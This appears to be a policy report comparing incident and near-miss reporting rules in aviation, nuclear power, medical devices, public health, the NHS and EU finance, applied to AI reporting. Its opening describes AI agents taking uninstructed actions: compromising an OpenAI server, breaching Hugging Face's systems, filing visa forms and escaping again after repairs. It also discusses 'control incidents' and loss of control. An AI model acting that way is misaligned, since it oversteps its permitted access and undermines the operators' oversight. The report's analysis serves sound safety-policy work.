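The day after the meeting, three federal agencies that deal with technical standards and cybersecurity (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer describes their central term, the "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls its operator had set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by planting hidden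 instructions for the agent to read.

This definition depends on what the agent did, so applying it requires neither an injury nor an estimate of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach and the compromise of OpenAI's own server both meet it easily. Staff discovered the server compromise on 5 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, so a company following these practices could have classified it as a control incident without knowing what happened later. The visa forms probably count too, although people could disagree about whether 20 incomplete applications are "significant".

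The practices also cover a "control near-miss", an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of one. Hindsight can more easily distort the judgement of whether such a risk existed, since a reviewer usually knows whether the safeguards held.

The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, and strengthen their controls before restarting systems. OpenAI made repairs before it restarted its tests on 7 July, but its agents reached the internet again the next day.

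## Reporting systems in other industries that rate potential harm

The "control near-miss" is a new category for AI companies, but organisations in other fields have long had to report events because of what could have happened. Their rules differ in how much the person classifying an event must estimate. An airline's safety officer judges how close a flight came to an accident, a nuclear regulator calculates the danger from a model of the plant, and a health ministry can sometimes just check whether the disease is on a list.

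### Accidents and serious incidents in aviation

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation contains the international rules for investigating air accidents. *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2024), an article by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), quotes its definitions. An event is an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft has major damage or is missing. A serious incident is an event whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". The difference between the two "lies only in the result".

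Since a 1992 amendment, Annex 13 has required countries to notify and investigate serious incidents as well as accidents, so it combines a harm-based trigger with a risk-based one. If two airliners miss each other by a few metres, investigators should be told, just as they would be if the aircraft had touched.

To decide whether an accident was highly probable, Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority (AAIA) considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident and which defences remained. It ignores defences that had already failed. It classifies the event as a serious incident if an accident was credible and few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented one. If several more defences would all have had to fail, it classifies the event as an ordinary incident.

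In aviation, the labels "accident" and "serious incident" are a poor guide to how dangerous an event was. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) quotes an example from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. A near collision between two aircraft in flight counts as a serious incident, while a baggage vehicle badly damaging a parked aircraft counts as an accident, although the near collision is more dangerous. EASA rated the 114 accidents and serious incidents of commercial airlines in 2017 by risk, and rated 11 of them as lower risk. These figures don't include dangerous events that received neither label.

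In one such event, in July 2013, a fire started in an empty Boeing 787 parked at Heathrow. It met neither definition in Annex 13, but the AAIB's chief inspector used a power under British law to investigate it as a serious incident. The investigators traced the fire to trapped battery wires in an emergency beacon and made 14 safety recommendations. The same fault could have started a fire in flight, but without that power nobody would have had to investigate it.

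### One take-off with two endings

Airlines receive far more reports than investigators do, so they need a quick way to rank them. A working group of aviation safety specialists developed Event Risk Classification (ERC) for this purpose in about 2008. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a guide from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains how it works. A reviewer answers two questions:

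- If this event had become an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The answers give a row and a column in a matrix of risk values:

| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
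| Major: one or two deaths, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column "not effective" covers actual accidents and also events in which only luck or exceptional skill prevented one.

A takeoff from Belfast in July 2017 shows how the scoring should work. The crew of a Boeing 737 bound for Corfu entered an outside temperature of −52°C into the flight computer instead of 16°C, so the engines delivered only 60% of their maximum thrust. The crew did not notice how slowly the aircraft was accelerating until it was close to the end of the runway. It lifted off at the very end, hit a light 36 centimetres tall 29 metres further on, and climbed slowly. The crew applied full thrust about 4 kilometres later. Nobody was hurt, the aircraft was undamaged and the flight continued to Corfu.

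The most credible accident was a high-speed collision with the ground or an obstacle, which would probably have killed many people. According to the AAIB, the aircraft escaped only because the ground beyond the runway was open and free of obstacles. The event therefore falls in the "catastrophic" row and the "not effective" column, which gives it a score of 2,500.

Suppose instead that a gust holds the aircraft down for two more seconds, and it crashes beyond the runway. The crew made the same error and the same barriers failed, so the row and column are unchanged. A reviewer who applies the method correctly should again give a score of 2,500.

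However, the safe landing makes other answers tempting. A reviewer might credit the crew with a late recovery and rate the barriers "minimal", which reduces the score to 500. If the reviewer also thinks the likely accident was a damaged aircraft with a few injuries, the score falls to 100. Neither answer refers to the actual outcome, but both are easier to give when the aircraft reached Corfu than if it had crashed.

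Reviewers can also exaggerate potential harm. The AAIB notes that the Belfast take-off could have been catastrophic if an engine had failed at a critical moment. That is true of many take-offs, and an engine is very unlikely to fail in those particular seconds. ICAO stresses that the question is about the most credible outcome, which can differ from the worst one. The distinction does not matter at Belfast, because the low thrust was dangerous enough with both engines running.

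### A European scheme that lets the outcome back in

The EU has a related method for aviation, the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the scheme to rate "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". A later Commission regulation required national aviation authorities to use it from January 2023.

A score consists of a letter for the severity of the worst likely accident and a number for the barriers that remained. The regulation lists eight barriers in order and gives them weights from 1 to 5. For example, the design of the aircraft has a weight of 5, a warning system 3 and a late recovery 1. The reviewer identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still working. A table converts this sum into a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means that the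 accident happened.

The Belfast take-off gets the letter X if more than 100 people could have died. Its number depends on what the reviewer thinks stopped the accident:

| Reading of the event | Sum of weights | Score | Value when adding up events | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft crashes | 0 | X0 | 1,000,000 | Red |
| Only luck prevented a crash | 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| The crew's late recovery prevented it | 2 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
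| The crew's awareness prevented it | 4 | X2 | 10,000 | Red |
| The same, and a warning system would also have worked | 7 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |

The colour is fairly robust, since reviewers can disagree about the crew and still rate the event red. But the last reading shows a weakness in the scheme, which allows reviewers to assume that a barrier remained when they lack information about it. That assumption would have been wrong at Belfast, because the flight computer could not warn the crew about the temperature, but a reviewer might not have known this in the first few days.

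The scheme also does not fully ignore the outcome, as it is meant to. A crash and a lucky escape are both rated red, but the crash counts ten times as much when an authority adds up a year's events. This weighting makes little sense as a measure of the danger before take-off, since the two flights were equally dangerous until the gust. It would be reasonable if the aim were to measure the harm done and luck prevented nine out of ten such accidents. ERC avoids the problem by putting crashes and lucky escapes in the same column.

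*European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for EASA (Pelchen-Medwed, 2023), suggests that investigators look for serious incidents among the red scores and the highest yellow ones, where there may have been one barrier left, "sometimes luck". It also advises countries to agree in advance whose score takes precedence if investigators score an event that the aviation authority has already scored.

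### Nuclear power: a calculated danger

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge how close an event came to disaster mainly by calculating a probability, rather than by relying on a reviewer's impression. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* covers operating events at American nuclear plants, and its results are in a public database. The NRC set up the programme in 1979, after an outside review of its risk assessment methods, to rank the events most likely to have led to severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred".

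The calculation depends on the kind of event. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was broken or unavailable for a time, they calculate how much this raised the probability over that period. The NRC's cut-offs are the same for both kinds of result:

- An event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million.
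- It is a significant precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000.

For some disturbances, a figure specific to the plant can replace the lower cut-off.

Analysts treat equipment that failed as having failed, but equipment that worked, such as a pump that started normally, keeps its usual probability of failing. This directly addresses the problem of the near miss, because the plant gets no credit for a good outcome. In the hospital, the equivalent would be to record the error in the order as a fact but assign the pharmacist's intervention its usual probability of success.

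The FitzPatrick plant in New York State had a precursor in April 2024. A failed gasket had caused an oil leak in one of its emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails. In its list of that year's precursors, the NRC gives the event's duration as 195 days and rates it "white", a category for increases in risk of roughly 1 to 10 in a million.

Invented figures show why the duration matters. Suppose a plant's normal chance of core damage is 10 in a million per year, and a broken generator raises it to 16 in a million. If the generator stays broken for 195 days, the increase is:

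(16 − 10) × 195/365 ≈ 3.2 in a million

That is above the cut-off. If staff had found the fault after 30 days, the increase would have been only 0.5 in a million, and the event would not have counted. Both results would be the same if the grid had never failed, because the calculation does not depend on whether it actually did.

Counting events still requires a rule. A faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania appears twice in the same list because it affected both reactors there. A reader comparing totals could mistake it for two independent problems.

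The main limitation is the need for a good model. Nuclear engineers know how the parts of a plant depend on one another and have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the safeguards around an agent. If they calculated the chance of catastrophe after a breach to several decimal places, most of the figures would be guesses made by people who already knew how the breach had ended.

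### Medical devices: if the fault happened again

Under American rules for medical devices, a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again in that device or a similar one the manufacturer sells. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is necessary to protect the public.

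Under this wording, a reviewer has to decide what the same fault would do to future patients, rather than how close a particular patient came to dying. Knowing the outcome can easily bias a judgment about how close that patient came. If the hospital's dosing software counted as a device, its maker would have to consider what confusing pounds with kilograms would do on another day, with another pharmacist on duty.

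The FDA reads "likely" broadly and has explained that a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is not remote. A 1% chance would arguably qualify, so the maker would probably have to report the caught error. The hospital would not have to, because American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

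The actual outcome still affects reporting, because once a malfunction has caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. The presumption ends after two years without another such case, or sooner if the manufacturer has data showing that the chance is remote. If two companies sold equally dangerous devices but, by chance, only one company's device had caused a serious injury, that company would find it much harder to justify not reporting the next malfunction.

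The presumption may still be a good rule. An injury proves that the fault can hurt someone, which a manufacturer might otherwise deny, and it is some evidence of how often the fault does so. The presumption probably gives this evidence too much weight when a device has been used millions of times, but the manufacturer can then cite that record to rebut the presumption.

### Disease outbreaks: a list and four questions

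The International Health Regulations require 196 states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become an international emergency. Governments have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If it qualifies, they have a further 24 hours to notify WHO and must then keep supplying information.

Some diseases need no assessment. As WHO (2023) lists them, these are smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. A single case is enough, even if the patient recovers. For other events, officials answer four questions:

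- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government has to notify WHO. An outbreak can therefore qualify before it has hurt many people, if it is unusual and could spread.

A second list of diseases is easy to confuse with the first. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains that officials must always put cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases through the four questions, but do not necessarily have to report them. Anema, Druyts and colleagues' *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* describes both lists in one passage as if every disease on them were automatically notifiable.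 Busy officials could probably blur the distinction too, since researchers evaluating the rule did.

Member states amended the Regulations in 2024, but the main tests of how officials apply the questions date from 2009 and 2010.

### Whether countries agree on the same outbreak

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent descriptions of ten fictional outbreaks to the national offices responsible for notifying WHO. Offices in 142 countries replied, nearly three-quarters of those invited. Seven experts judged the same cases, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts agreed on it.

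The offices were good at recognising events that needed reporting and much less good at ruling out the rest:

| Type of event, according to the experts | Number of events | Offices that agreed with the experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Notifiable | 5 | 82% |
| Not notifiable | 4 | 51% |
| Experts disagreed | 1 | No correct answer |

When opinion was divided on an event, the most popular answer typically had the support of only 55% of offices. If every office had answered yes or no, two chosen at random would have agreed about half the time, as if they had tossed coins. Even with 80% support for one answer, two offices would agree only 68% of the time. A regulator could therefore report high agreement with the majority while pairs of reviewers often contradicted each other.

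None of the ten cases described how the outbreak ended, so hindsight bias cannot explain the disagreement. The Dutch doctors who read cases without being told the outcome also disagreed widely with one another.

Offices had particular trouble agreeing on the predictive question about international spread. Across the nine cases to which the four questions applied, fewer than 60% of offices chose the most popular answer on ten occasions, five of which concerned spread. Offices agreed more readily when the facts were clear, for example that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, or that an accident causing burns and blast injuries would not spread abroad.

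Other disagreements came from missing thresholds. One case described a moderate rise in dengue fever, and the offices disagreed about whether it was serious. Haustein and colleagues conclude that only a numerical limit on dengue incidence could produce complete agreement. Another case involved bacteria that resisted every available antibiotic. Most offices thought it serious, so their decision depended on whether it was "unusual or unexpected". A growing problem can be expected in general even when a particular outbreak is unusual.

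Many officials also did not always follow the rule that an event is notifiable if it meets at least two criteria. About 64% of the offices broke it at least once, in either direction, and this affected 15% of all their assessments. On average, they thought that 71% of the events met at least two criteria but that only 66% were notifiable. When asked for their personal opinion, they said they would have reported 62%. The formal instrument therefore seems to have made officials more inclined to report, though by less than its rule required.

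The always-notify list did better but was not foolproof. One case described wild polio, which every country has to report. The highest agreement on any event was 91%, so at least 9% of the offices did not say they would notify WHO about the polio case. The survey may have contributed, because it made offices answer the four questions even for polio.

Agreement with the experts was higher among offices that used the instrument more often and among those in richer countries, but these two factors together explained only 15% of the variation in scores. The average office matched the experts on 6.2 of nine cases, compared with about 4.5 expected from guessing yes or no at random.

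Gomez and colleagues applied the idea of an always-notify list to AI. In their framework, a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control triggers immediate escalation even if nobody has been harmed. They tested the framework on ten cases. A flaw in a platform for AI agents met its separate near-miss criterion because the damage was moderate but could have been severe. Yet the framework excluded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, which the researchers labelled a near miss. They applied the criteria themselves, so the test does not show whether independent reviewers would agree.

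A list works best when the listed event is easy to recognise. A laboratory can identify smallpox, and a developer can often establish that someone has copied its model's weights. "Loss of control" requires more judgement, much like "unusual or unexpected". Officials may agree that it belongs on the list but disagree about whether a particular agent was out of control.

### Whether the actual ending still influences the rating

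To test these methods directly, researchers could give different reviewers the same event with one of two endings and compare their ratings of potential harm. No published study appears to have done this with ERC, the European aviation scheme or the four questions for outbreaks. ICAO's guide describes ERC as less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because reviewers do not have to estimate how often an event will occur. But the guide reports no measurement of agreement between reviewers. Because ERC rates only past events, reviewers also know how each one ended, and the guide's argument does not account for this.

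The closest evidence is Plaum and colleagues' finding that doctors who knew of a bad outcome thought it had been more likely. ERC reviewers make a related judgement when they decide how effective the remaining barriers were, so they may well be prone to the same bias. Having to name the barriers gives them some protection, because a reviewer who rates the Belfast take-off as moderately safe must identify what made it so.

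Airline staff may not report a near miss if they take as little warning from it as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, and a scoring method can only rate events that are reported.

An airline's safety department could run the missing experiment with little effort by taking 20 old reports, removing the endings from half the copies, and having officers from another airline score them. If reviewers who saw only the error and the state of the barriers gave the same scores as those who also saw the safe landing, the method would be preventing hindsight bias as intended.

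### England's NHS gives up its threshold

England's National Health Service has abolished its "serious incident" threshold. Under the Serious Incident Framework of 2015, hospitals had to decide whether an event met the threshold and, if it did, normally had 60 working days to investigate it. The definition included deaths and severe harm, but it could also include near misses, because an event's outcome does not always reflect how much harm a repetition could cause.

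In August 2022 NHS England published its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and expected hospitals to adopt it by autumn 2023. NHS England thought the old thresholds were hard to define and tied investigations too closely to individual events. The new framework has no category of serious incident. Hospitals write a plan for which kinds of event to examine, based on how much they expect to learn and what improvement work is already under way. They can hold a short team discussion about one event and a full investigation of another.

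NHS hospitals must still investigate deaths that more likely than not resulted from problems in care. They must also investigate "never events", which are preventable errors on a national list, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The NHS has therefore kept a trigger based on harm and a list of events that always require investigation, but has dropped the general judgement of seriousness.

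This change removes one opportunity for hindsight bias, since nobody has to argue about whether a caught dosing error was "serious". The bias can still enter when reviewers decide whether poor care probably caused a death, which is the kind of judgement that knowing the outcome distorted in the medical experiments. It can also enter when hospitals choose their priorities, because they rely partly on past records, which usually document harmful events better than near misses.

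Evidence on the framework's results is limited. A group of early adopters tried an introductory version starting in 2020, and NHS England revised the framework based on their experience. The trial mainly tested whether hospitals could put the framework into practice, and it does not establish that patients became safer. Serious incident counts can't be compared before and after the change either, because hospitals no longer use that category.

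The NHS example is also a weaker argument for abolishing reporting thresholds than it may seem, because the old threshold determined how thoroughly a hospital had to investigate. Staff still record patient safety events of every severity, including those that caused no harm, in a national system. An AI regulator that dropped its threshold without such a system would hear about fewer events.

### Volume, silence and what near misses teach

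Systems that record potential harm have to process many unremarkable events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts in the American nuclear programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262, or about 1 in 240, exceeded the precursor cut-off of 1 in a million. Only 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000, and three exceeded 1 in 10, including the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

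The danger was concentrated in a few events. If every precursor had been at the bottom of its range, the top three would have accounted for 84% of the total probability of core damage. If the others had been at the top of their ranges, the top three would still have accounted for at least a third. Sampling reports to save work is therefore risky, because a programme that reviewed a random tenth of them would probably have missed all three.

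Grouping repeated faults is safer. The FDA, for example, lets device manufacturers report many routine malfunctions in quarterly summaries, as long as they report new or more dangerous problems separately.

Missing reports may be a bigger problem than surplus ones. In a survey, Haustein and colleagues found that the outbreak instrument was sensitive, but they also cite an audit in which WHO concluded that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". WHO partly compensates by searching for signs of outbreaks itself. An office that can identify a notifiable event in a survey may still fail to notify WHO about a real one, for reasons unrelated to the rule's wording.

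A survey of 133 national offices by Anema and colleagues suggests several reasons for delay. Of these offices, 95% found the instrument always or usually useful, and 89% thought the 24-hour deadline reasonable. But 40% needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could notify WHO. In interviews, officials worried that an early report would cause unnecessary alarm, media attention or restrictions on trade and travel. AI companies have similar reasons to delay, since an early report can worry customers and investors.

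Some offices would not have heard about an event at all, because they lacked access to data on some of the hazards the Regulations cover. Nearly 95% had access to data on new kinds of human influenza, but only 39% had data on chemical contamination and 29% on radioactive spills.

Other systems have achieved much better coverage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the federal database. Reports come from at least ten sources besides the main one, and air traffic staff supply 7% of them. A bird strike is also easier to recognise than a near miss, because it leaves physical evidence and nobody has to imagine a worse outcome. The federal aviation regulator separately runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, so a mechanic who notices a fault can report it without relying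 on a pilot.

The people who judge reports also need a common reference point. Half of the offices in Anema and colleagues' survey wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and two-thirds wanted more worked examples for training. In aviation, ICAO notes that nobody has reviewed ERC since 2010 and that the group responsible for it no longer meets. This means no one is responsible for noticing if airlines have come to interpret "minimal" and "not effective" differently.

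In return for this work, near misses provide information that accidents do not. Between mid-2003 and mid-2023 the AAIB investigated 126 accidents in commercial and emergency-service flying and 279 incidents and serious incidents. The table shows how many of the investigations led to safety recommendations:

| Type of event | Investigations | With recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 126 | 65 | 52% |
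| Incidents and serious incidents | 279 | 116 | 42% |

Accident investigations were somewhat more likely to produce a recommendation, but incident investigations produced more in total because there were more of them. The comparison makes near misses look slightly more useful than they are, since the AAIB investigated only the incidents it thought were worth investigating. Still, if it had investigated only events that caused harm, it would have lost nearly two-thirds of the investigations that led to recommendations.

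One of these cases, which attracted little press attention, involved an Airbus A340 in 2007. One engine lost power in flight and a second began to lose power, because fuel was not moving properly between the tanks and no warning had appeared. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. The investigation led to redesigned fuel systems on two types of Airbus and a new requirement for independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft.

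Near misses can also be easier to investigate. The aircraft is usually intact, its data are easy to retrieve and the crew can explain what they saw and did. The AAIB adds that investigators face less outside pressure and fewer concerns about blame. But investigators have to hear about the event before the evidence disappears, and at that stage the first account is often incomplete and nobody can be sure how likely an accident was. The AAIB advises anyone in doubt to report the event and leave the assessment to the investigators.

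## Keeping a classification tied to what was known

People who report early will sometimes report the wrong class, so a reporting rule has to allow reclassification. It is hard to tell whether a change is based on new facts about the event or only on how the event turned out.

When a rule asks how dangerous an event was, one way to check a change in classification is to ask whether the new information would justify it if the event had ended the other way. In the hospital case, the discovery of forty earlier unit errors passes this check because it would matter even if the patient had lived, but the death alone does not pass. The check is slightly too strict because, as Hedden argues, an outcome can be a legitimate clue when the file contains little information. But it does catch the large, unexplained changes in classification that matter most.

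### Fukushima's provisional ratings

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, and governments use it to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the regulator changed its rating three times within about a month. The Government of Japan (2011) gave these reasons:

| Date | Provisional level | Evidence |
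|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Loss of the emergency system that injects cooling water, at two reactors |
| 12 March | 4 | An explosion, and a release of more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in a reactor core |
| 18 March | 5 | Fuel damage at two more reactors, and a release of several percent of the core material |
| 12 April | 7 | Two estimates of the total release into the air |

Some accounts leave out the early ratings. For example, NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* gives level 5 as the initial rating.

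These changes are not signs of hindsight bias. The first rating was based on a lost safety function, before the regulator had confirmed any release of radioactive material. The later ones depended on how much had escaped, so the rating was bound to rise as the release grew and as estimates of it improved. Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced level 7 in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), which attributes the change to information obtained after 18 March, calls the rating temporary and leaves the official level to an expert committee.

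The last change also involved regrouping. UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) reports that reactors 1, 2 and 3 previously had separate level 5 ratings, but the level 7 rating treated them as one event. The figures show that the higher level did not depend on adding the reactors together. The lower of the two estimates was equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, and level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. If the three reactors released 370,000 between them, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, which is enough for level 7 on its own.

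The Japanese government accepted that it should have announced level 7 sooner. Whether the regulator was careless on 18 March is a separate question. Most of the local monitoring posts had stopped working at the start of the accident, so a fair reviewer would need to know which measurements the regulator had that day and what a careful analyst could have concluded from them.

The rating of a smaller event at the same site changed twice, first because of new facts and then because of a new rule. In August 2013 a tank leaked contaminated water, and Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), rated the leak level 1. Mitev (2013), in *Japan NRA Revises Classification Of Water Tank Leak To INES Level 3*, reports that the NRA soon raised the rating to level 3 because the plant's operator had supplied new information, including a high level of radioactivity in the water. The NRA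 (2015) later gave the final rating as "not applicable" because it had decided that incidents at a wrecked plant were not necessarily comparable with those elsewhere. A table that listed only "1, 3, not applicable" would omit these reasons and make the regulator look indecisive.

Repeated changes also have a drawback. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned Japan in its *Draft of points for answer to the Permanent Mission of Japan* that "frequent changes of rating will not help" to explain the situation with this leak clearly. It also suggested that Japan prepare to explain why it wanted to rate this leak when it had not rated similar earlier ones.

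### How the EU's financial rules handle a change of class

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. Its detailed rules are unusually explicit about reclassifying incidents.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects critical services and also meets either of two conditions. One is a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses. The other is reaching at least two thresholds from a list that includes:

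- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service;
- an impact in two or more EU countries;
- costs that exceed €100,000 or are likely to;
- damage to the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough.

Under the last threshold, a newspaper article can help make an incident major. This rule is deliberate, not a bias, but it ties the incident's classification to something other than the failure itself.

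A firm has four hours to notify the authority after classifying an incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm decides only later that the incident is major, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) gives it four hours from that decision. Late reclassification is therefore an expected part of the process and does not necessarily mean that the firm missed the first deadline.

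Downgrading an incident is harder. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) allows a firm to reclassify a major incident as non-major only if it "at no time fulfilled" the criteria. Suppose a bank's payment system fails for three hours and thieves take €150,000, which the police recover a week later. The incident stays major because it met the criteria when it happened, and recovered money does not reduce the costs counted under the rules.

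The word "likely" leaves some room for hindsight bias. If the bank expected costs of €120,000 and the final bill was €80,000, a reviewer who knows this may conclude that the costs were never likely to exceed €100,000 and that the incident never qualified. To counter this, the bank needs a record of its original estimate and the reasons for it.

### Seven design choices

AI reporting rules could borrow some of these features and others from medicine, aviation and public health. Nobody appears to have tested any of the seven below on AI incidents.

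| Design choice | Existing use | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dated record of the first judgement | DORA | People misremember their earlier estimates, but recording them does not stop later bias |
| Second rating without the outcome | Partly, in English breast screening | Hiding outcomes changed verdicts in radiology and mock trials |
| Separate fields for actual and potential harm | Aviation | No test comparing the same event with two endings |
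| Always-report events | Outbreaks, DORA | High but incomplete agreement in a survey |
| Grouping of small events | DORA, medical devices | No test of its effect on hindsight |
| Logged reason for every change | DORA, for downgrades | None |
| Protection for early reports | Proposed for AI | None on classification |

#### A dated first judgement

Whoever first classifies an event writes down the class, the estimated danger, the evidence and the time. Sidhu and colleagues propose a version of this record for AI in which the authority gives the first report a number, later reports refer to it, and software stamps the time on each. Reporters also mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. DORA's form has separate fields for when the firm detected an incident, when it classified the incident as major and which criteria it applied.

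This gives later reviewers a better basis for comparison than memory. Its main weakness is that staff who write "10% chance of serious injury" may be producing evidence for a future lawsuit, so they have a reason to be vaguer. The record also can't provide a foresight judgement if the company discovers the event only after the harm. The dates need definitions too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the Commission's AI reporting template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

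#### A second rating without the outcome

One of the seven choices is to remove the outcome from the file and give the file to reviewers who have not heard about the event. This choice has the most direct experimental support, but reviewers may guess the outcome or recognise a famous case.

Comparing ratings from informed and uninformed reviewers is better for auditing many incidents than for settling one. In the Dutch experiment with doctors, estimates for the trauma case had a standard deviation of about 26 points, and learning that the case ended badly raised the average estimate by about 11. If one informed and one uninformed reviewer each rate a single incident, ordinary disagreement alone gives the difference between their ratings a standard deviation of about 37 points (26 × √2), so an 11-point gap could easily be chance. Averaged over 100 incidents, the difference has a standard deviation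 of only 3.7 points, and an 11-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. An authority could therefore learn more from re-rating a yearly sample of incidents than from getting a second opinion on its most notorious one.

#### Separate fields for actual and potential harm

Two fields let a company record that nobody was hurt without implying that nothing dangerous happened. DORA has a similar arrangement for cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident. Firms may report these voluntarily, and the notification lists the criteria the threat would have met "if the cyber threat had materialised". Two fields also let analysts count harm and danger separately, so they are less likely to mistake a year in which dangerous incidents happened to cause little harm for a safe one.

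However, the person filling in the second field has usually just filled in the first. A death recorded in the first may raise the estimate in the second, as it did among the Dutch doctors. Asking about potential harm before injuries might help a little, but only if the reporter doesn't already know about the injuries.

#### Events that companies always report

A list replaces the estimate of danger with a question of fact, such as whether someone outside the company has copied the model's weights. This may keep decisions steadier, as precedent possibly did when judges ruled on police searches. The survey of outbreak officials suggests that lists improve agreement but don't guarantee it.

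The wording of a listed trigger can still be ambiguous. DORA's automatic trigger covers "malicious" access, and it is unclear whether that includes an AI agent that breaks into a bank without being told to. A list can also omit kinds of events nobody has thought of, so it works better alongside a general test than in place of one.

#### Grouping small events

DORA treats minor incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such groups every month. The EU's cybersecurity rules for certain other companies include nearly the same test, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024).

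The fixed monthly check is valuable because people otherwise go looking for related events after a disaster. But under a harm-based trigger, grouping events adds up only the harm that occurred. If an AI system's dosing errors slightly injured fifteen patients, the group might be reportable even though no single injury was. Two hundred errors that pharmacists caught would add up to zero harm, so a rule meant to capture near misses must also count potential harm.

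#### A reason for every change

Anyone who changes a classification chooses a reason: new facts about the event, newly discovered harm, a revised threshold, or a correction of an earlier mistake. They also give the date when the new fact came to light. These records would have made the history of the Japanese water leak easy to follow, and they make changes without new evidence easy to spot.

A reviewer influenced by hindsight could still sincerely select "new facts" because the old facts now look more significant. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the fact was already in the first record. But people search more thoroughly for facts after harmful events, and the log cannot correct for that.

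#### Protection for people who report early

Companies may not report an incident because an early report could later be used as evidence against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours, which protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay a sum upfront and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

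Legal protection for incident reports should make it less risky for companies to give candid first estimates. But if the protection also covers the underlying conduct, a company could gain immunity for recklessness by reporting it promptly. A narrower rule could stop authorities from using the report itself as proof of fault but let them establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. Neither version protects a company from bad publicity, which may worry it more than legal penalties.

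### Gomez and colleagues' stress test

Gomez and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to run real AI incidents through a set of criteria. Because their framework is for international escalation, it has a higher bar than a national reporting law. They started with 27 possible considerations from other fields and reduced them to eight criteria, which a reviewer applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
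2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
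7. Does irreversible damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a fault that affects other systems or countries?

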